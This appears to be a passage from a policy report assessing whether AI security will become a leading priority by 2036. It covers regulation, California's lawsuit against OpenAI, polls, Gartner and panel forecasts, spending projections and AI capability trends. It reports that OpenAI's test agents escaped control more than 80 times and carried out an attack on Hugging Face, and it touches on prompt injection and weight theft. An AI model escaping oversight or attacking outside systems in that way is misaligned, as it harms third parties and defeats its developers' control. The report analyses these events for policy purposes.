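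The Cyber Resilience Act will probably do more to protect ordinary companies than any of the laws written for AI. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. That duty becomes more valuable if AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and using it, although lawmakers were mainly thinking of cameras, routers and office software. A high-risk AI system that meets the act's security requirements also counts as meeting those of the AI Act. This is how proponents of the absorption argument expect the law to develop.

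State legislators have mostly focused on AI issues other than security. All 50 US states considered AI bills in 2025, and 38 adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. These dealt with subjects such as deepfakes, chatbots, health care and the government's own use of AI. The White House has proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the policy database AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a law could remove California's requirement that companies explain how they protect their model weights, unless Congress enacted a replacement.

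### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The case is an early test of whether a developer is liable when its model harms strangers. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, which are activities that endanger the community at large.

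Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment it had not properly secured. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

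OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the detailed reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first point is a weak legal defence, since a danger can be common in an industry and still be unlawful. But it could matter to a judge deciding whether OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer.

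Public nuisance claims have had mixed results in California. Three former makers of lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after losing such a case, but in 2021 a judge in Orange County rejected a similar claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI's case differs from both because its own agents carried out the attack on its own computers, and no customer or doctor made a decision in between.

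A win for California would partly correct the incentive problem Brundage describes. Bonta argues that other people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' experiments. If developers had to pay for the damage their models do to strangers, they would have a reason to prevent it even without a new law.

However, the alleged failure was a safety failure, and the result would be harder to apply to stolen models. If a thief copied a model and used it to attack a hospital, the developer could blame the thief. California would then have to show that the developer had guarded the weights carelessly and that this made the attack foreseeable. The developer's easiest defence would be that it had met a recognised standard, such as one of RAND's levels, so even the threat of a suit might encourage companies to adopt one.

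### Who briefs the senators

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to hear about the "extraordinary dangers" of AI from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and two other researchers, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. A week earlier Hinton had said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not unreasonable". Rob T. Lee, who teaches people to investigate computer intrusions at the SANS Institute, objected that nobody in the room had spent a career in cybersecurity or incident response.

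In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) wants investigators to establish what happened and what it cost when a model breaks out of a test, as they would after any other break-in. He also gives figures useful to the senators' debate. Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack took METR and the safety group Redwood Research about $400,000 worth of AI use over six days, and OpenAI's own clean-up cost between $4 million and $15 million by outside estimates. Lee argues that an AI botnet would also be expensive to run, unlike Mirai, whose hijacked cameras cost the attackers nothing.

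Lee has a professional interest in having his field represented, and his complaint is a little too broad, since Cotra had helped METR investigate that attack. The cost of running an AI botnet also does not show that one is unlikely, because criminals can use stolen accounts, as the ShinyHunters suspects did. But he is right about who had the senators' attention. They attended because of fears about losing control of AI, and the people who would have to contain an escaped agent were not there to brief them.

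### What voters worry about

The public wants AI companies to slow down, but rarely because of hackers. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025, 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Respondents could name many worries without ranking them, so the Reuters/Ipsos poll measures how common a fear is rather than how strongly people feel it.

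In a Gallup poll from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that slowed development, and only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. This is strong support for caution, but the question combined safety with security, and most people probably take "data security" to mean the security of their own bank details and medical records, not of a model's weights.

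Gallup also regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2025 the most common answers were the government, the economy and immigration, and hardly anyone said AI. Concern may well have grown since, after a year of incidents and warnings. But people who say they want AI rules when asked may still vote on the price of food, so politicians are fairly free to leave AI security to specialists.

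### How high security ranks

The policy record gives almost no support to the broad reading. Washington put growth and exports first for most of 2026, and Burnham moved AI to the top of his international agenda mainly because he feared losing control of the technology. So attacks are not clearly the main concern even among the dangers of AI.

The middle reading has better support under the loose version of the claim. Within six months, the American president ordered a national effort to find and fix software flaws, and the British prime minister ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. AI-driven attacks are probably among both governments' top few technology concerns now. But the cuts at CISA and the slow progress of the British bill suggest that this priority may not be firm, and one or two years of alarm would also fit the early part of Downs's cycle.

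Under the strict version, protecting AI systems is still a minor part of laws about other things. Governments have largely left the security of model weights to the companies that own them. A requirement to report every theft of a leading model's weights, even if no one is harmed, would be a better sign that priorities had changed than another AI security institute.

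## Forecasts to 2036 and the record of earlier ones

Most dated forecasts about AI security are for 2027 to 2031, so they can only partly test a claim about 2036. Many come from Gartner, which sells research both to executives who buy security products and to the companies that make them, and often announces predictions at its own conferences. Security vendors have a more obvious interest, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a survey of 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime, warns that commercial incentives may inflate many of their headline figures. Forecasting platforms and expert panels have less to sell, but few of their questions concern attacks on AI systems.

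### What Gartner expects to go wrong

Gartner (2024) predicted in August 2024 that by 2027, 17 per cent of all cyberattacks and data leaks would involve generative AI. This has already happened if "involve" is defined as broadly as IBM's "AI-enabled" label, which covers very different uses of AI and applies to one in four malicious breaches. Under a narrower definition, it may never be possible to show that the prediction came true, because victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

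Gartner has also predicted, in several versions, that a quarter of breaches will come through AI agents by 2028. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reported the original, which covered abuse of agents by outsiders and by malicious insiders. In June 2026 Gartner (2026) attributed the quarter to poor machine identities, meaning the logins that programs use, and to missing policy controls. If a hidden instruction tricked an agent with its own login and sensible permissions into leaking a contract, the leak would count under the 2024 wording but arguably not under the later one. By October, according to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner was predicting "AI agent abuse" again. Anyone checking the forecast in 2028 will therefore have to decide which version to test. On a broad count it could come true before then, since more than 20 per cent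 of the breached organisations in IBM's study already reported an attack on their AI models or applications.

In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that 25 per cent of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9 per cent in 2025. This forecast is easier to check because it includes a baseline. The increase would be substantial, but five minor incidents a year are unlikely to change a board's priorities.

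Gartner predicts that access control weaknesses and prompt injection will account for over half of successful attacks on agents by 2029. This is probably right, because the two cover most of the obvious ways to attack an agent. The forecast concerns only the share of attacks, so it would hold even if agents suffered just ten successful attacks worldwide that year, as long as six were prompt injections.

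Forrester made a riskier prediction, that in 2026 a company's use of AI agents would cause a publicly disclosed data breach and employees would lose their jobs over it, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth that still trails software*. The Hugging Face break-in comes close to fulfilling the first half, although those agents were in a test. Outsiders will struggle to check the second half because companies seldom explain why somebody left.

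### Forecasts of attention

In March Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, half of companies' incident response effort would go to incidents involving AI applications they had built themselves. Its analyst Christopher Mixter said most security teams lack clear processes for such incidents, so resolving them takes longer. If these incidents made up a quarter of the total, each would have to take three times as much work as an ordinary one for the forecast to come true. That outcome would strongly support the narrow reading, measured in people's time instead of product sales, though teams would presumably get faster with practice.

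Gartner also expects more than half of enterprises to use AI security platforms by 2028. Only about a sixth of organisations in BCG's survey had limits on what agents may do, so such protection would have to spread quickly. It could, because large vendors are adding these features to products that firms already own. The forecast could therefore come true even if boards never discussed AI security.

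Two of the March predictions are hard to take at face value. Gartner expects a third of all IT work through 2030 to consist of putting companies' data in order so that AI can use it securely. That would make the middle reading true almost by definition, but much of this work is maintenance that was already overdue, such as deciding who may open old files, and nobody publishes a count of IT work by purpose. Gartner also says that by 2027 manual compliance processes will "expose" 75 per cent of regulated organisations to fines above 5 per cent of their global revenue, which could be true even if no regulator fined anyone.

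At its June conference, Gartner said that markets, regulators and customers increasingly treat cyberattacks as inevitable. If so, boards might give cyberattacks no more attention than before, even if losses doubled.

One of the few forecasts that reach the mid-2030s dates from June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gartner (2022) predicted that by 2035 AI would handle 90 per cent of the detection of cyberattacks and 60 per cent of the response, and would alert people only when an attack passed a set threshold. That outcome would fit the argument that AI will make computers easier to defend. It would also mean that security staff spent much of their time protecting the AI used for defence.

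### What panels and crowds expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey round from May and June 2026. The panel predicted the cybercrime losses that victims would report to the FBI under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

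The last row of the table is an extrapolation, not anyone's forecast. It continues the growth of the previous three years, when reported losses rose from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, or about 27 per cent a year.

| Reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
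| Growth of 2022 to 2025 continued | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects lower losses in 2031 than the recent trend would produce, though experts give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in that case. Perhaps they think the last few years were unusual, or find large numbers hard to believe. They also expect AI as able as the best humans to raise losses by only about half. Many respondents expected deception to drive the increase, and fraud may depend less on an attacker's skill than on how many people will believe a convincing voice. The totals cover all cybercrime, with or without AI, so they are only indirect evidence on the loose version of the claim.

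The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62 per cent, superforecasters at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Both expert groups thought that such an event, if it happened at all, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third by then. Forecasters most often pictured cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the errors would be safety failures.

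Other forecasters are much more pessimistic. In October 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 40 per cent chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or cost at least $200 billion before 2032. The panel's experts gave a far less severe event at most a 25 per cent chance by 2031. On one of the few public questions that test the strict version, Metaculus also showed an 11 per cent chance that an attack on AI systems would cause a significant American blackout before 2028.

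The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that such a restriction may come sooner than the experts expected.

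*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for a single large attack. Halstead and Righetti study worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively in 2017. Both worms relied on leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. These exploits worked on widely used software, gave the attacker extensive control and needed no click from the victim. Halstead and Righetti argue that making such exploits is by far the hardest part of building a worm, so AI that could do it would remove the main obstacle.

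A small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters estimated the risk if, with AI's help, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could make such an exploit in three months. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm within a year roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, so the figures indicate little more than the order of magnitude. But a $10 billion worm would cost about four times as much as Code Red and its successor, without adjusting for inflation, and would hit many firms at once, and losses of this kind have changed priorities before.

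The available forecasts on model theft have too few participants to be much use. In May 2026 Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* showed a 41 per cent chance that one of four leading companies would disclose the theft of a model's weights before 2027. Manifold uses play money, and one trader's bet of 78 units had just moved the price by almost four percentage points. That trader put the chance at 18 per cent and pointed out that a company would have to notice the theft and then admit it. With less than a month left in 2026, no such disclosure is known. The 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm* give a 7 per cent chance of confirmation that the agents in the Hugging Face incident also took OpenAI's weights.

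### How earlier predictions turned out

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, who later wrote *Why Security Comes First*, and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered about the next five years. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, better targeted and harder to trace, and expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. They were right about the direction. Cloned voices and tailored phishing are now routine, and AI agents do have weaknesses. But the most serious known cases came in 2025 and 2026, after the period the report covered, and it gave no percentages that could be checked.

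In October 2019 Gartner predicted that through 2022, 30 per cent of "all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Lifeboat Foundation reposted a Microsoft announcement that quoted this forecast as a compelling reason to secure machine learning. Nobody seems to have counted AI cyberattacks in those years, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong. Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, changed it to 30 per cent of all cyberattacks, a much larger claim. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* repeated the forecast without its deadline.

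The closest thing to a check on the forecast is a Gartner survey that VentureBeat cites in the same article. It found that 41 per cent of organisations had experienced an AI security incident. Of those incidents, 27 per cent were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure and 60 per cent were data compromises by an insider. The 27 per cent is close to the forecast, but it is a share of all incidents, not of attacks.

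Security Magazine's *48% of CISOs claim AI security is their biggest concern* (2023) reported that figure from a 2023 survey by Team8, a venture firm that invests in security companies. Three years later, products for securing AI took about 1 per cent of security spending. The survey also asked CISOs where their budgets would grow, and those answers predicted spending fairly well. The leading answers were identity and cloud security, both of which are still far larger than AI security.

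Forecasts of total spending have been even more accurate, at least over short periods. In August 2024 Gartner forecast that the world would spend $212 billion on information security in 2025. Its later figure for that year was $218 billion, about 3 per cent higher.

Crowds have correctly expected AI-enabled cyber disasters not to happen. In Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), forecasters gave a 0.5 per cent chance of an AI cyberattack causing such a disaster before 2025. In Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), they gave a 0.4 per cent chance of a major attack in which language models played an important part. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered critical infrastructure in the G20 countries up to July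 2026. Its 67 forecasters ended at 4 per cent, although a two-hour outage could be enough to count. None of the three events happened. But these were the crowds' last forecasts, made when little of the period remained, and being right about attacks that didn't happen is poor evidence that a crowd would foresee one that did.

### Extending Gartner's figures to 2036

No research firm appears to have published a forecast of AI security spending for 2036, so the best available option is to extend forecasts for 2030. Software Strategies Blog's *$26B in identity deals closed in 2026* reports that Gartner expects firms to spend $16.4 billion on securing AI in 2030, or 4.4 per cent of the $372.8 billion for all information security. If total security spending then grew by 10 per cent a year, close to the 9.9 per cent that Gartner expects for 2030, it would reach about $660 billion in 2036.

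Spending on securing AI would reach about $63 billion in 2036 if it grew by 25 per cent a year after 2030, or about $227 billion if it kept growing at its 2026 to 2030 average of about 55 per cent a year. The table also shows results from a lower starting point, the $8 billion forecast for 2030 in Dell'Oro Group's *AI Systems Security Market to Rise from Zero to Nearly $8 B* (2026).

| Forecast for 2030 | Share of security spending in 2030 | Share in 2036 at 25% growth | Share in 2036 at 55% growth |
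|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, $16.4 billion | 4.4% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Dell'Oro, $8 billion | 2.1% | 4.6% | 17% |

If AI security had a 34 per cent share in 2036, the narrow reading would almost certainly be true. A 9.5 per cent share would be slightly smaller than the one Gartner expects cloud security to have in 2030, so AI security would be a substantial speciality but probably not the leading one.

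The higher growth rate, 55 per cent a year after 2030, is hard to believe because it would reverse the slowdown that Gartner forecasts. Gartner expects growth of 83 per cent in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027, and its figures for later years imply about 61 per cent in 2028 and an average of 46 per cent a year in 2029 and 2030. The higher rate would also take spending on securing AI above all security spending by 2040, which is impossible. If growth instead kept slowing at about the same rate, the share in 2036 would be about 9 per cent.

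That isn't a prediction either, because the starting point for 2030 is itself a forecast, for a category Gartner first counted in June 2026. Gartner then raised its forecast of all security spending in 2030 by $19.5 billion. The segment that contains securing AI rose by $20.3 billion, so Gartner slightly cut its forecast for the other segments combined. The total changed that much in three months, mostly because Gartner decided to count a new category, so a projection ten years ahead deserves little confidence. The result also depends on how spending is labelled, since protection that firms buy as part of a larger platform may never appear in the category.

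Labels can also overstate spending on securing AI. Software Strategies Blog says securing AI will be the largest line in enterprise security by 2029, but that line is "other security software", which Gartner expects to reach $37.6 billion in 2030. Securing AI would be less than half of that total, and about half of what is spent on protecting laptops, servers and other devices.

### If AI moves faster or slower

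All of these forecasts depend on how quickly AI improves. METR measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

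If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year. On that trend, models would manage tasks of nearly seven working weeks by November 2027 and more than a working year by November 2028. By 2036 the figure would exceed 100 million working years and the measure would be meaningless. The trend is good evidence about the next year or two, but not about a whole decade.

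Forecasters have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematical questions. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year later, in November 2026. Halstead and Righetti's experts expected AI to make moderately skilled hackers capable of worm-building exploits in 2031, while the superforecasters expected this in 2029. Since Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti think both dates look conservative.

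Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts for software "much too conservative". METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR has changed its tasks since January.

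Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In a debate published in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave full automation an even chance of arriving by 2040. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had recently moved towards the faster view, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) expected AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

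If Erdil's median forecast is right, companies would hand work to agents throughout the 2030s, and the spending projection above would at least rest on roughly the right assumptions. Vendors would have time to absorb AI security, as they are absorbing other specialities. If Patel is right, the projection is nearly useless. A stolen model could do the work of the best experts in any field, which would make Brundage's case for guarding model weights far stronger. Defenders could also use such models to rewrite and verify most of the world's software, so rapid AI progress would not necessarily make the world insecure.

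Suppose, for illustration, that the broad reading has a 30 per cent chance of coming true if an intelligence explosion arrives before 2029 and a 3 per cent chance otherwise. The overall chance is then about 8 per cent using Erdil's 20 per cent probability of an explosion, and about 17 per cent using 50 per cent, the lower end of Kokotajlo's view. Doubling or halving the assumed 30 per cent would change the result about as much as switching from one forecaster to the other, so agreement on the pace of AI would still leave much of the dispute about security unresolved.

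Progress may also be uneven in a way that matters for security. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models remain weaker on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Software can check whether an exploit works or a proof is valid, so attacking and repairing ordinary software are both suited to fast progress. Deciding whether an agent should obey a particular sentence in an email takes judgement. AI could therefore become excellent at attacking and repairing software several years before anyone can trust it to handle email.
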